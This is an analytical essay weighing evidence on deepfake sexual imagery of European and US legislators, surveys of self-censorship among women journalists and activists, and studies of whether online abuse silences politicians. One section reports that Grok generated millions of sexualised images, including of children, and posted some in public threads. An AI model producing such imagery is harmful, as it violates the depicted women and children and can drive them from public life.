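Age, seniority and the other characteristics in the model seem to explain almost none of the difference between women and men. Firth's correction alone is enough to produce the small drop from 35 to 33. For a single yes-or-no characteristic, the correction amounts to adding half a person to each of the four counts, and doing that to the crude figures gives 33.

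Because the crude ratio depends on only nine men, its usual 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 18 to 68. The choice of sites may also have widened the gap, since some of them specialise in pictures of women and the list might have missed a site devoted to fakes of men. But this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The tools also favour female targets. Shultz notes in an essay for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that studies disinformation, that many nudification apps do not work on pictures of men.

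Among women, current and former cabinet ministers and party leaders were substantially more exposed than their junior colleagues. Shultz infers that political success harms women in a way it doesn't harm men. If so, a woman might enter parliament but be deterred from accepting a promotion. However, senior politicians have usually been in public life longer, so they have had more time to accumulate traces on these sites, and the audit did not establish when each page appeared.

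The study also compared members of parliament only with one another. To know how much entering politics adds to a woman's risk, we would need to run the same search for similar women outside parliament, such as candidates who narrowly lost.

### How many of the hits are images?

Shultz found live fakes of 38 members, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026). Even if all 38 were women, they would be 2% of the women he searched for, compared with the 7.3% he counted as exposed. One of the 38 cases was a downloadable model of a member's likeness on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fewer than ten others may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software. Generative AI may therefore have produced only about three-quarters of the live cases.

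A follow-up audit, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), searched 200 sites in late September for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). It counted 46 women (about one in six women MEPs) and four men as exposed. Many of the 50 had hits of several kinds, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 50.

| What the search found | MEPs | What we can infer |
|---|---|---|
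| A manipulated sexual image, live on the site | 8 | A fake exists |
| A gateway page | 22 | Visitors can make a fake in a few clicks |
| A page, source material or a request under the member's name | 11 | Somebody probably wants a fake |
| A search result whose content is no longer findable | 37 | There may have been a fake, or only a misused name |
| A search result from a site the authorities had taken down | 26 | The member's name was on a site of this kind |

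All eight MEPs with live images were women. News reports have often blurred these distinctions. The Portuguese public broadcaster RTP said in *Sensação horrível* (2026) that all 50 had appeared in deepfake pornography. According to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026), the president of the European Parliament told members that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of them.

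Gateway pages should be counted, but not as images. Some of the pages Shultz found in July also rated the women's bodies and linked to their social media accounts. A politician who found such a page about herself would have good reason to be afraid, whether or not anyone had used the image-making tool. An audit can't detect the pictures that visitors make with the tool on their own devices.

The weakest evidence comes from search results that don't lead to any content. Shultz and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the content may never have existed, because sites sometimes use a politician's name just to attract traffic. Eight of the nine men in the national parliaments appeared only in results of this kind, so excluding those results leaves at most one man, too few for a meaningful ratio. Ordinary users also may not see these results. A month after the authorities seized a site called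 CFAKE, Shultz's search engines still returned 47 records from it, but he could not find them through a normal Google search.

The test with invented names shows that the sites don't create a page for every name someone types in, but it doesn't settle whether the traces are real. A site that copied names from a list of well-known people would also pass, since invented people are on no such list. The test was also too small to rule out a false-match rate of up to about 3%, even though it found no false matches among 93 names. That is far higher than the 0.2% of men whom Shultz counted as exposed. Real people who are known locally but have no national profile would have made a better comparison.

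In other ways the audit probably misses a lot. It covers known sites on the open web, but the fake image of Gráinne Seoige circulated on WhatsApp. She would not have been in the audit anyway, because she never won a seat. Any woman who had already resigned over a deepfake would also be missing, so survivorship bias affects counts of images as well as surveys.

The total also depends on when the search takes place. Shortly before Shultz published, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized eight of the sites he had searched, which contained material on 19 of the members. A search a few months later would have produced a different total even if nobody had made or deleted any pictures.

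### Did deepfake laws make a difference?

In one study, members of parliament in countries with laws specifically about deepfakes were no less exposed than members elsewhere. Shultz had earlier found that legislators in countries with explicit laws were "meaningfully less likely to appear". His EDMO essay gives these preliminary results from a search of about two dozen sites for roughly 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. Seniority predicted little in the first study but a good deal in Shultz's, while gender mattered most in both.

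Neither result is strong evidence about whether the laws work. Both studies compare countries at a single moment. Everyone in a country lives under the same law, so however many politicians the studies include, the larger one has only 27 observations for this question and the smaller one has eight. One or two unusual countries could produce either result.

A parliament may also be more likely to pass a law after its own members have been targeted, which would make an effective law look useless. Italy's offence dates only from October 2025, nine months before the search, while some of the traces could be years old. A person who makes a fake of an Italian politician may live in another country and post it on a site based in a third.

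The larger study shows that politicians still appear on these sites in countries that have such laws. Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement rather than to the laws themselves, but his model doesn't measure enforcement, so it can't show whether the laws would work if enforced. He may be right, since Italian prosecutors can act only after the victim complains.

A better test would record when each fake first appeared. Researchers could then compare the number of new fakes before and after a country passed its law with the number in countries without one, much as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did for pornography forums after the American law.

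### The US Congress in 2024

The first count of this kind covered the US Congress. In December 2024, the news organisation The 19th reported that the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that researches disinformation, had searched 11 well-known deepfake sites for members' full names, nicknames and abbreviations. It found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual imagery depicting 26 members. Twenty-five of those members were women, or nearly 16% of the women in Congress. Younger members were more likely to be targeted, but party and region made no difference.

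The 19th reported that women were 70 times more likely than men to be targeted, which looks like an odds ratio. If the 25 women targeted were nearly 16% of the women in Congress, there were about 158 women and 377 men in total. Women's odds of being targeted were then about 71 times men's, but their probability was only about 60 times as high. Both figures are based on a single targeted man and would have roughly halved if the researchers had found a second.

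So we can't conclude from the figures of 70 and 33 that the gap between women and men is wider in the United States than in Europe, or that it has narrowed since 2024. We also can't infer a trend from the shares of women exposed, because each search used a different list of sites.

| Count | People searched for | Sites | Women found | Men found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2024 | About 535 | 11 | 25 | 1 |
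| National parliaments in the EU, July 2026 | 5,872 | 160 | 138 | 9 |
| European Parliament, September 2026 | 720 | 200 | 46 | 4 |

The American researchers searched the fewest sites, but the share of women in Congress they found in synthetic sexual imagery was more than twice the share Shultz found for women in Europe's national parliaments. One possible reason is that members of Congress are better known internationally than most European MPs.

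The researchers told the office of every affected member what they had found. Soon afterwards, the imagery of most of these members disappeared entirely or almost entirely from the sites. The researchers could not explain why, and said it might be a coincidence. They pointed out that women without the resources of a member of Congress would be very unlikely to get such a quick response.

Researchers can count the legislators who appear in synthetic sexual imagery because every parliament publishes a list of its members. There is no such list of journalists or activists, so figures for them mostly come from self-reports. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists' safety and press freedom* identified 58 incidents in Europe between 2022 and 2026 in which someone used AI to obstruct or intimidate a journalist. In 17 of them, the purpose was to use the journalist's reputation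 to promote a scam. The incidents come from a database to which journalists submit reports, so researchers can't use them to estimate what share of journalists are affected, and they leave out anyone who never discovered the fake. Surveys that ask women whether they have been deepfaked miss the same people.

### Millions of images from Grok

Counts of images are much larger than counts of people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images in January 2026, including 23,000 of children. Shultz cites the estimate in his September audit and says prosecutors could hardly deal with so many cases.

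An estimate like this depends heavily on how the researchers sampled images and what they counted as sexualised. A picture of a woman in a bikini might count under one definition but not another. This may be one reason the 3% that Fontana and colleagues found from February onwards seems low compared with three million images, though Grok's behaviour may also have changed.

Even an accurate count of images would not measure how many people were affected. Three million images could depict three million women once each, or a few thousand women hundreds of times each. The count also leaves out how many of the women were politicians, journalists or activists.

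The Grok images may matter more for deterrence than the share of them that show public figures suggests. Grok posted them in public threads on X, sometimes under the woman's own post, where she and her followers were likely to see them, whereas a fake on an obscure website can go unnoticed for years. The audits of parliaments are poorly suited to finding such pictures because they concentrate on specialist deepfake sites. They could easily miss a case like that of Emma Fourreau, a French MEP who, Saliou reports, complained in July 2026 that accounts belonging to political opponents had used AI to manipulate her image.

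Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Deepfake Boom Is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* calls Grok the most prominent case so far but notes that many other apps can produce similar imagery. Shultz cites research by Open Measures on a 4chan board where users commissioned deepfakes from one another. Daily activity there nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board shut down in May. Those figures measure demand but, again, not the number of people depicted.

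### Did the people depicted know?

Direct deterrence requires the target to know about the attack, and people often find out by accident. Nina Jankowicz, who founded the American Sunlight Project, learned from an automated Google alert in 2023 that she had been deepfaked. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, described at a press conference opening her laptop at work and finding nude pictures of herself that she had never taken. Some of the members of Congress may not have known until the researchers contacted their offices. Shultz and colleagues write that the harm often goes unseen until it has spread.

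A fake can't deter a woman who never hears of it, though it may still lose her votes or a job. Fear can also spread well beyond the women depicted. According to *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026), 119 MEPs wrote in an open letter about the September audit that every young woman considering a political career now has to reckon with this happening to her. The letter contains no evidence that women reckon with it or that any have changed their plans. If they have, news coverage of the audit may be part of the reason.

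The number of women deterred could be higher or lower than the number depicted in synthetic sexual imagery. All 138 women in Shultz's count were still in parliament when he searched for them. His audit does not record which of them knew about the material, or whether any spoke less, avoided a subject or decided not to stand again because of it.

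## What do women journalists and activists say they have stopped doing?

In late 2025, UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, surveyed women journalists, activists and writers in 119 countries about online abuse. Of the 641 women whose answers the researchers analysed, 41% said they censored themselves on social media because of the abuse, and 19% said they did so at work. These answers are good evidence that abuse leads many women to hold back, but much weaker evidence of how common this is, whether it is increasing, or how much of it is due to AI.

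### The women who answered

Two briefs share the main title *Tipping point*. The first (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported how much abuse the women surveyed had experienced, and the second (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reported how they had responded. The survey ran from 27 August to 13 November 2025 in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. It covered what the researchers call online violence, which includes harassment, threats, surveillance, image abuse and doxxing (publishing someone's address or other private details).

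The researchers analysed only 874 of the survey's 1,588 valid responses, leaving out the 45% of people who didn't answer all the key questions. The results could be too high if women with a lot to report were more willing to finish a long questionnaire about abuse, or too low if women who found it painful gave up.

| Share of women who reported | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other public communicators | All women |
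|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online violence in the course of their work | 75% | 72% | 76% | 70% |
| AI-assisted online violence | 19% | 28% | 30% | 24% |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images | 5% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Self-censorship on social media | 45% | 43% | 50% | 41% |
| Self-censorship at work | 22% | 20% | 26% | 19% |

In most rows, the figure for all women is lower than the figure for every profession. This is possible because respondents could choose more than one profession, and the researchers counted a woman who was both a journalist and an activist in both columns. Women counted more than once seem to report more abuse and more self-censorship than the rest.

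Journalists reported the least AI-assisted abuse, yet they censored themselves about as often as activists did. This doesn't rule out AI as the main reason for holding back, because three overlapping groups are too few to show a pattern and the professions differ in many other ways. A better test would compare women within each profession who had and had not experienced AI-assisted abuse, but neither brief reports that comparison.

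### Why 24% reported AI-assisted abuse and only 6% reported deepfakes

About 133 women said they had experienced AI-assisted abuse, and about 38 reported deepfakes or manipulated images, so at least about 95 of the 133 must have meant some other form of it.

The question about AI was broad. Posetti and colleagues asked women whether, "to the best of your knowledge", any online violence they had experienced had involved AI. A woman could answer yes because of insults she thought a chatbot had written, a copy of her voice, or fake accounts run by software. The question also had no time limit. Karen Davila, a television journalist in the Philippines, told UN Women that after she moderated a presidential debate in 2016, bots posted tens of thousands of vulgar and threatening comments on her accounts every hour. A woman with that experience could reasonably answer yes, although it happened years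 before generative AI was widely available.

Many women also can't know whether AI played a part in their abuse, because an insulting message looks much the same whether a person or a program wrote it. Some will have blamed AI wrongly, and others will have missed it. The 24% is best read as the share of women who believe AI was involved.

The 6% is for the questionnaire item "Deepfakes or manipulated images/video", so it does not measure synthetic sexual imagery either. The item includes pictures altered with ordinary editing software and fakes that are not sexual. Davila, for example, has found deepfakes of herself selling dubious health products and walking out of a studio. But the figure misses any fakes that the women never discovered.

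The briefs don't report how these 38 women reacted. Even if all of them censored themselves on social media, they would make up only about one in seven of the women who did. The group is also too small for a precise estimate, since the 95% margin of error would be 16 percentage points either way if half of them had censored themselves.

The second brief announced a comprehensive report that would look more closely at AI-assisted abuse. In October 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *How Big Tech unleashed a new wave of misogyny against journalists* still quoted the first brief.

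### Did self-censorship really rise by half?

Five years earlier, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education and culture) and the International Center for Journalists (a non-profit) ran a similar survey. Posetti and Shabbir published the full study, *The Chilling*, in 2022. Of the 714 women journalists who took part, 214 (30%) said they censored themselves on social media. In 2025, about 159 of 351 women journalists (45%) said they did. Posetti and colleagues describe this as a 50% increase.

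They checked it with a two-proportion z-test, which compares the difference between two shares with the difference that chance alone would typically produce. The formula is

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in 2020 and 2025, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of women, and *p* is the share in both samples combined (373 out of 1,065, or 35%). The difference is 15.3 points and the square root is 3.1 points, so *z* is about 4.9. If the true rate had been the same in both years, two random samples would differ this much only about once in a million times.

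But neither sample was random. The researchers chose suitable groups to approach (purposive sampling), and participants passed the survey on to people they knew (snowballing). The z-test accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, so it can't detect whether different kinds of women answered in 2020 and 2025.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60% of women who cover politics and 20% of other women journalists censor themselves in both years. If a quarter of the women in the first sample cover politics, the overall rate is 30%. If five-eighths of those in the second sample do, the rate is 45%, even though no woman has changed her behaviour. Such a large difference between the actual samples seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

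Other results from the two surveys are consistent with such a shift. The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence hardly changed, from 73% to 75%. But the share who linked it to offline attacks or harassment rose from 20% to 42%, the share who had gone to the police from 11% to 22%, and the share who had taken legal action from 8% to 14%. The published results could mean that abuse became much more severe but no more common, or that the 2025 survey reached more women who had suffered severe abuse, which would raise all of these figures together.

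The two samples also overlap, because the researchers invited women from the 2020 survey who had agreed to take part in further research. This breaks the test's assumption that the samples are independent, but it probably doesn't exaggerate the result. A woman's answers in the two years are likely to be similar, which makes the difference between the samples less subject to chance. The women who answered twice could provide the best evidence, since comparing each woman's answers across the two years would remove most differences in who took part, but the briefs don't include this comparison.

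In snowball sampling, people also tend to recruit friends and colleagues with similar experiences, so responses from 351 women may provide no more information than a much smaller random sample. The rise would lose statistical significance only if each survey were equivalent to a random sample less than a sixth of its size, so this clustering alone is unlikely to explain it.

The size of the increase also depends on how many women answered the question about self-censorship in 2020. The 30% is a share of all 714 women, and Posetti and colleagues state that all 714 answered that question. But several questions were optional, and only 625 women answered whether they had experienced online violence. If only 625 answered the self-censorship question too, the 2020 rate was 34%, and the increase was 11 points instead of 15. That would still be statistically significant (*z* ≈ 3.4), but self-censorship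 would have risen by a third instead of a half.

The wording of the question also changed. In 2020, the researchers asked how the level of online violence affected the women's "journalism practice" and their dealings with sources and audiences. In 2025, they asked women to tick the ways they had reacted. A general question about reactions may prompt more women to mention what they do on their personal accounts.

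Some of the 15-point increase seems likely to be real, because none of these problems alone is big enough to explain all of it. It is impossible to say how much is real.

The rise in self-censorship probably did not happen because more women journalists had been deepfaked. In 2020, 29 of the 714 women (4%) reported deepfakes. In 2025, about 16 of 353 (4.5%) did, even though the 2025 question also covered manipulated still images. Even if all 16 had censored themselves, they would make up only a tenth of the women journalists who did. AI could still have contributed in other ways, for example by making women afraid of being deepfaked in the future, but the survey was not designed to detect that.

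There is no comparable trend for activists, because UNESCO's 2020 survey covered only journalists. Columbia Journalism Review mistakenly described both surveys as UN Women studies of human rights defenders, activists and journalists.

### Silence after an attack and silence before one

In 2025, Posetti and colleagues asked women how they had reacted to "the online violence I experience". This question measures direct deterrence, since it assumes that the woman has already been attacked. In their summary of key findings, however, they write that 41% of the women censored themselves "to avoid being abused", which sounds more like anticipatory deterrence. If a woman censors herself after one attack to avoid the next, that is still direct deterrence, and her answer doesn't show whether colleagues who have only seen others attacked do the same.

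The survey may have inadvertently picked up some anticipatory deterrence. About 265 women journalists said they had experienced online violence through their work, but 351 answered the question about reactions, so roughly 86 of them had not reported any. If some of those 86 ticked "I self-censor on social media", they may have been thinking of abuse outside work, or of abuse they feared. The researchers could find out how many ticked it by comparing each woman's answers to the two questions. If none of the 86 ticked it, then 60% of the women journalists who had experienced online violence through their work were censoring themselves on social media, compared with the published 45%.

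Anticipatory deterrence occurs in journalism. Francesca Donner, who edits the online publication The Persistent, told UN Women that her colleagues wonder before publishing a story, "are we going to get attacked?" Fear can deter journalists even when AI is not involved. Carola Richter and Jannis Grimm, who studied German reporting on the Middle East conflict, discussed this effect in an interview for the Europäisches Journalismus-Observatorium, *Schon die Erwartung negativer Konsequenzen kann dazu führen, sich zurückzuhalten* (2026) ("Merely expecting negative consequences can lead people to hold back").

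UN Women's article also suggests that cases like Davila's could put women off careers in journalism. That is plausible, but a survey of women who already work in journalism or activism can't test it.

The answers also don't show how much the women gave up. Someone who deletes an occasional joke and someone who stops covering an entire subject could tick the same box, so the main figures don't distinguish between them. An Indian environmental journalist gave a more specific account in the second brief. After thousands of WhatsApp messages called her a traitor, local right-wing activists confronted her relatives, and she and others began to withdraw from investigative reporting. The public loses far more from this than from someone posting less on social media.

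Police and employers have encouraged some of this silence. Of the women who had gone to the police in 2025, 24% said officers had made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects in public. Posetti and Shabbir found that some news organisations had also told women to avoid such subjects, and in the worst cases had suspended or dismissed a woman while she was being attacked. A journalist who follows her editor's instructions may describe that as self-censorship. This fits Penney's conformity theory better than Schauer's inequality, and it means that employers could reverse some of the silence even if the attacks continued.

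### Why the researchers did not use a random sample

Researchers need a sampling frame (a list of everyone they want to study) to draw a random sample, and none exists for the world's women journalists or activists. Posetti and Shabbir explain that countries do not share a common basis for counting journalists, which ruled out a representative survey. People responsible for misogynistic abuse could also easily target an open survey about it with fake responses. To prevent this, the researchers distributed theirs through the closed networks of UNESCO, professional associations and groups that work on press safety and gender equality.

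This approach has other advantages. Earlier research focused on rich and English-speaking countries, but six of the ten countries with the most participants in 2020 were in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Women are also more likely to describe humiliating experiences to an organisation they trust.

However, using networks to keep saboteurs out of a survey also affects which women receive it. A woman who has asked a press-safety group for help is more likely to receive its survey than one who has never needed help. That probably makes the figures too high. But women who have withdrawn from professional life may also have left these networks, which would make the figures too low.

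Both briefs state that the results are "not generalizable", but add that many of the patterns may apply more widely. That seems fair for the kinds of abuse women face and how they respond to it, but it is much harder to defend for an exact percentage, and harder still for a change between two percentages. UN Women nevertheless publicized the 45% figure and the 50% increase without mentioning the limitation.

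Better surveys are still possible on a smaller scale without a global list. Some countries keep registers of journalists, and many unions have lists of members. A researcher could draw names at random from one of these and send each person a single-use link, which would also keep out saboteurs. The results would cover only one country or union and would miss many freelancers, but repeating the survey would give a trustworthy trend. Activists have no register, so researchers could record who recruited whom and how many other activists each person knows, then give less weight to people with many contacts. This corrects some of the bias of snowballing, but only under strong assumptions about how people pass surveys on.

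### Other surveys of journalists and activists

Posetti and Shabbir list several other surveys of journalists. They quote how many respondents had experienced abuse or worried about it, but not how many had withdrawn because of it.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Women's Media Foundation and International News Safety Institute, 2014 | 921 women journalists | 23% had experienced intimidation, threats or abuse online |
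| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, 2015 | 186 women journalists in Europe and North America | Most had experienced online threats and abuse |
| Council of Europe, 2017 | 940 journalists in 47 countries | 53% had experienced cyber harassment |
| International Women's Media Foundation, 2018 | 597 people, mostly North American women | 63% had been harassed or abused online at least once |
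| Committee to Protect Journalists, 2019 | 115 women journalists in the US and Canada | 90% in the US and 71% in Canada called digital harassment the most significant threat |
| Canadian industry survey, 2021 | Women in the Canadian news industry | 69% had experienced online threats and harassment in the past year |

Posetti and Shabbir acknowledge that these surveys are not directly comparable, but think that together they suggest the problem has grown much worse. The table only weakly supports that. The rise from 23% in 2014 to 63% in 2018, for example, comes from asking different groups different questions.

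Evidence on activists is even thinner. According to AIthropology Lab's *Defending as a network* (2026), the network IM-Defensoras recorded 9,091 digital attacks on women human rights defenders in Mexico and Central America between 2020 and 2025, a quarter of all the attacks it recorded. This count includes only attacks that came to the network's attention, and one woman may account for dozens of them. It also doesn't show who stopped campaigning afterwards.

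Interviews can explain why some people carry on. For *Stängda dörrar* (2026), Reportrar utan gränser, the Swedish branch of Reporters Without Borders, interviewed 25 local journalists before Sweden's 2026 election. Sixteen had experienced threats or harassment in the past year. Several said they would not let it stop them, though continuing could be very hard on them personally, and many described support from colleagues and courageous editors. The sample is too small to show how common such resilience is, and it includes only people still working in journalism. But their accounts suggest that the same abuse may silence fewer people in newsrooms that support them.

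The briefs on the UN Women survey leave out the answers of the 210 men who completed it, so the figures can't show that self-censorship is more common among women than among men. In a random sample, 210 men would be enough to detect a gap of about 11 points. Men who belong to networks concerned with gender equality and press safety may not be typical, but the survey reached women through the same networks, so comparing their answers would still be informative.

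People who have left the profession are the hardest to survey, which leads to survivorship bias, but the 2020 survey reached a few. In that survey, 30% of the women said they had censored themselves, 38% had made themselves less visible, 20% had withdrawn from all online interaction and 11% had missed work to recover. Twenty-nine women (4%) had quit their jobs, and 14 (2%) had left journalism altogether.

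The 2% may understate the share of women journalists whom abuse has driven out, because women who had left may have been less likely to take part in the survey. If they were only a tenth as likely to take part as women who had stayed, those 14 would represent 140, and the true share would be about 17%. The one-tenth is a guess, and the survey has no data for measuring the real figure.

The 2025 briefs give no figure for resignations, only individual accounts. A journalist and community organiser wrote that she had resigned in December 2023 because she could no longer cope with the pressure, but she did not mention AI. She was living at home on rice porridge and trying to recover her mental health.

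## Do politicians who are attacked online go quiet or leave office?

Online abuse leads many politicians to avoid particular subjects, and women do so more often than men. The evidence that abuse makes politicians post less overall is weaker, and findings are mixed on whether it drives women out of office. Nearly all the data predate wide use of generative AI, so they mostly show the effects of older kinds of abuse.

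### Ten million tweets from Brazil

Koch, Ghawi and colleagues (2024), in *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections*, tested whether women candidates tweeted less after receiving misogynistic tweets. They found Twitter accounts for 977 of 4,292 women candidates and kept the 445 whom other users had mentioned at least 100 times. They collected about 10 million tweets by or mentioning these women between January and November 2022.

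Koch and a research assistant labelled about 6,000 tweets by hand, and the team used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The classifier marked 263,900 tweets, or 2.7%, as misogynistic. The team defined misogyny broadly, including threats of violence but also a message telling a candidate that she had put on weight and needed a new photo.

The classifier labelled about 91% of the tweets in a test set correctly. But only 164 of those 1,222 tweets were misogynistic, so a program that labelled every tweet as not misogynistic would have been right about 87% of the time. The classifier missed 78 of the 164 and wrongly flagged 31 other tweets. (The study's supplement swaps the names of these two kinds of error, as its column totals show.) The 2.7% is therefore a rough figure. Random errors like these usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so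 they are unlikely to explain why the researchers found one.

To study silence, Koch and colleagues used the 143 candidates who had received at least five misogynistic tweets in some week. They compared how much each woman tweeted in a week with how much abuse she had received the week before, and fitted the line

*A*ₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*M*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*.

Here *A*ₜ is the number of tweets she sent in week *t*, *M*ₜ₋₁ is the number of misogynistic tweets she received the week before, and *ε* is the part of *A*ₜ that the line doesn't explain. Both numbers are in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. In the 2024 preprint, *β*₁ is −0.307 (95% confidence interval −0.347 to −0.266). For a candidate whose weekly total has a standard deviation of 20 tweets, receiving one standard deviation more misogynistic tweets would mean sending about six fewer tweets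 the next week.

A journal published the study in 2025. TUM, the Munich university where the researchers work, said the study had found a "measurable reduction" in tweeting after weeks of heavier abuse.

### How the method could create the result

Koch and colleagues fitted the line to only 19.5% of the weeks. For each candidate, an algorithm grouped similar weeks. The researchers then excluded the group with the least abuse and the fewest tweets, which they treated as her normal behaviour.

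This step can produce a negative slope even if abuse has no effect. Suppose a candidate receives heavy abuse in 10 weeks out of 100. She also tweets a lot in one week out of ten, whatever happened the week before.

| Abuse in the previous week | Weeks with few tweets | Weeks with many tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 81 | 9 |
| Heavy | 9 | 1 |

If we remove the 81 weeks with light abuse and few tweets, 19 weeks remain. She tweeted a lot in all nine that followed light abuse, but in only one of the ten that followed heavy abuse. This makes it look as if the abuse silenced her, although it had no effect on how much she tweeted. Statisticians call this error Berkson's paradox.

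Real weeks don't divide so neatly into light and heavy, but the problem remains. Suppose that abuse and tweeting are unrelated, and that each follows an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. If we remove the 80.5% of weeks in a square corner where both are low, the line through the rest has a slope of about −0.6, twice as steep as the study's −0.3. The real data will have a different shape, but this method alone could clearly produce the study's slope, so we can't tell from the slope whether abuse reduced tweeting, had no effect or increased it.

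The researchers also fitted a line for each candidate and found a negative slope for 94% of them. This adds little evidence, because they removed the quiet weeks in the same way for every candidate.

The election calendar could have had a similar effect. Misogynistic tweets became more common as the vote on 2 October approached, and many candidates presumably had less to tweet about once it was over. Candidates would then have tweeted less just after the heaviest abuse, even if none of them had read it. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the women read the abuse themselves, left it to their staff or ignored it.

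A better analysis would keep all 6,253 pairs of weeks. It would compare each candidate's tweeting with her own average and with other candidates' tweeting in the same calendar week. The researchers have put their data and code online, so someone else could do this.

Other details from Brazil suggest deterrence more strongly than the slope does. After the campaign began, 30 of the candidates' accounts disappeared or became private, and three more candidates restricted their tweets to followers. The study doesn't establish why. Manuela D'Ávila, a former congresswoman, said she didn't run in 2022 because of the constant attacks on her and her family. That is direct deterrence, but a study of candidates' tweets can't include someone who decided not to run.

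### Toxic replies in Germany

Jana Belschner and Linn Sandberg also found that candidates tweeted less after receiving a steady stream of toxic replies. They analysed 875,028 public Twitter messages between citizens and candidates during Germany's 2021 federal election campaign, as Belschner explains in *Online toxicity and political equality*.

The effect was strongest among right-wing candidates and those whose own tweets were toxic. Citizens tended to reply in the candidate's own tone, so hostile candidates received more abuse. Belschner suggests that the drop may be self-correcting, with aggressive politicians moderating their behaviour or tweeting less. It could also be a return to normal after a heated week. In either case, a fall in tweets isn't always a loss for public debate.

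Women did not receive more toxic replies than men, but they were more likely to face attacks on their party or policies, as were openly queer candidates and those with an immigrant background. Party leaders and ministers were the most likely to receive personal attacks. Belschner thinks women may receive no more abuse than men partly because they censor themselves in advance. Public messages can't confirm this, because they can show a woman withdrawing from Twitter only if she was active there to begin with.

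Her suggestion points to a problem for all studies of this kind. Politicians who avoid the subjects that attract abuse will receive less of it. A researcher who compares abuse with silence could then find that the most cautious politicians were among the least abused, and conclude that abuse had little to do with their caution.

### American state legislators who stayed

Surveys of politicians, including the National Democratic Institute's *Tweets That Chill* (2019), generally find that women experience more online hostility than men. Studies that count hostile messages often find the opposite. Jarman argues in *Toll of Trolls* that this is because most counts ignore what the messages say.

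Jarman collected three million tweets that mentioned members of the lower houses of US state legislatures between 2015 and 2018. She used a language model and human coders to identify hostile tweets and those that referred to the legislator's gender, appearance or family role. Tweets to women and tweets to men were about equally likely to be hostile. But among the most visible legislators, about 25% of the hostile tweets to women were about gender, compared with 15% of those to men.

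She then followed the careers of 1,247 of these legislators until 2023, using about 14 million tweets. The sample contains only people whose first names begin with A to I, because Twitter cut off researchers' access while she was collecting the data in alphabetical order. This should not bias the results much, since a first initial should have little to do with a political career, and the legislators she reached had a similar mix of gender, party and race to those she didn't.

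Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 370 women and 913 men, which makes 1,283 people, not the stated 1,247. It also reports that women chose to seek re-election 756 times (68.2%), but 756 would be 70.6% of the decisions listed for women. The percentages fit if the correct number is 675, so the digits may have been swapped. These look like slips and don't undermine the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

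At the end of each term, Jarman recorded whether a legislator sought re-election, ran for a different office or did neither, which she counted as leaving. Women left about 21% of the time and men about 24%. To see whether hostility played a part, she measured it in the tweets each legislator received in the six months before the candidate registration deadline. Her statistical model also accounted for legislators' visibility, fundraising, party, time in office and record of passing bills.

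She concludes that women were less likely than men to leave in relation to hostility. The estimates below show the change in the log-odds of running rather than leaving for each additional unit of gendered hostility. A positive number means legislators were more likely to run when hostility was higher.

| Choice compared with leaving | Estimate for men | Extra amount for women | Standard error of the extra amount |
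|---|---|---|---|
| Running for a different office | −0.60 | +2.59 | 0.10 |
| Seeking re-election | −1.01 | −0.44 | 3.48 |

In the first row, the total for women is −0.60 + 2.59 = 1.99. Men who received more gendered hostility were more likely to leave than to run for a different office, while women who received more were more likely to run. The 2.59 difference between women and men is large compared with its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

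The second row is much less informative. The 95% confidence interval for the extra amount runs from about −7.3 to +6.4, so the effect on women could be far worse than the effect on men, far better or the same. Yet most legislators were choosing between re-election and leaving, and women ran for a different office only 108 times. Jarman reports that a simpler model, which compares leaving with running for any office, supports her conclusion. Even so, her study is stronger evidence that hostility didn't drive women out in large numbers than that it had no effect on them.

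Running for a different office might be a response to abuse. A legislator could seek a lower-profile job to escape attention, or a more powerful one because the attacks made her angry. Jarman found that women were more likely than men to make either kind of move. Planning to run could also lead to abuse, because someone preparing to run for Congress will seek publicity in the months before the deadline, and publicity attracts abuse. Jarman allowed for the number of tweets mentioning each legislator, which should remove some but not all of this problem.

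In the tweets used to study careers, the women received about one and a half times as much general hostility as men, nearly twice as much gendered hostility and a third as much support, so better treatment does not explain why they stayed.

### Italian mayors who did not run again

Daniele and colleagues found the opposite in Italy, where women mayors were less likely to run again after an attack. Koch and colleagues, who summarise an early version of the study, report that women and men were about equally likely to run again overall. But among mayors who had been attacked, women were much more likely than men to leave politics.

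*Attacks on Women Who Rise Up*, a blog post about the study, reports that among mayors who had narrowly won their elections, 15.7% of women and 5.7% of men were attacked.

Towns run by women and men had similar levels of spending and corruption, so the attackers did not seem to be reacting to what the women did in office. Attacks on women were concentrated in places where women had gained the most power. Daniele and colleagues see this pattern as a misogynistic backlash. If they are right, a woman couldn't protect herself by changing her policies, which may make leaving more attractive.

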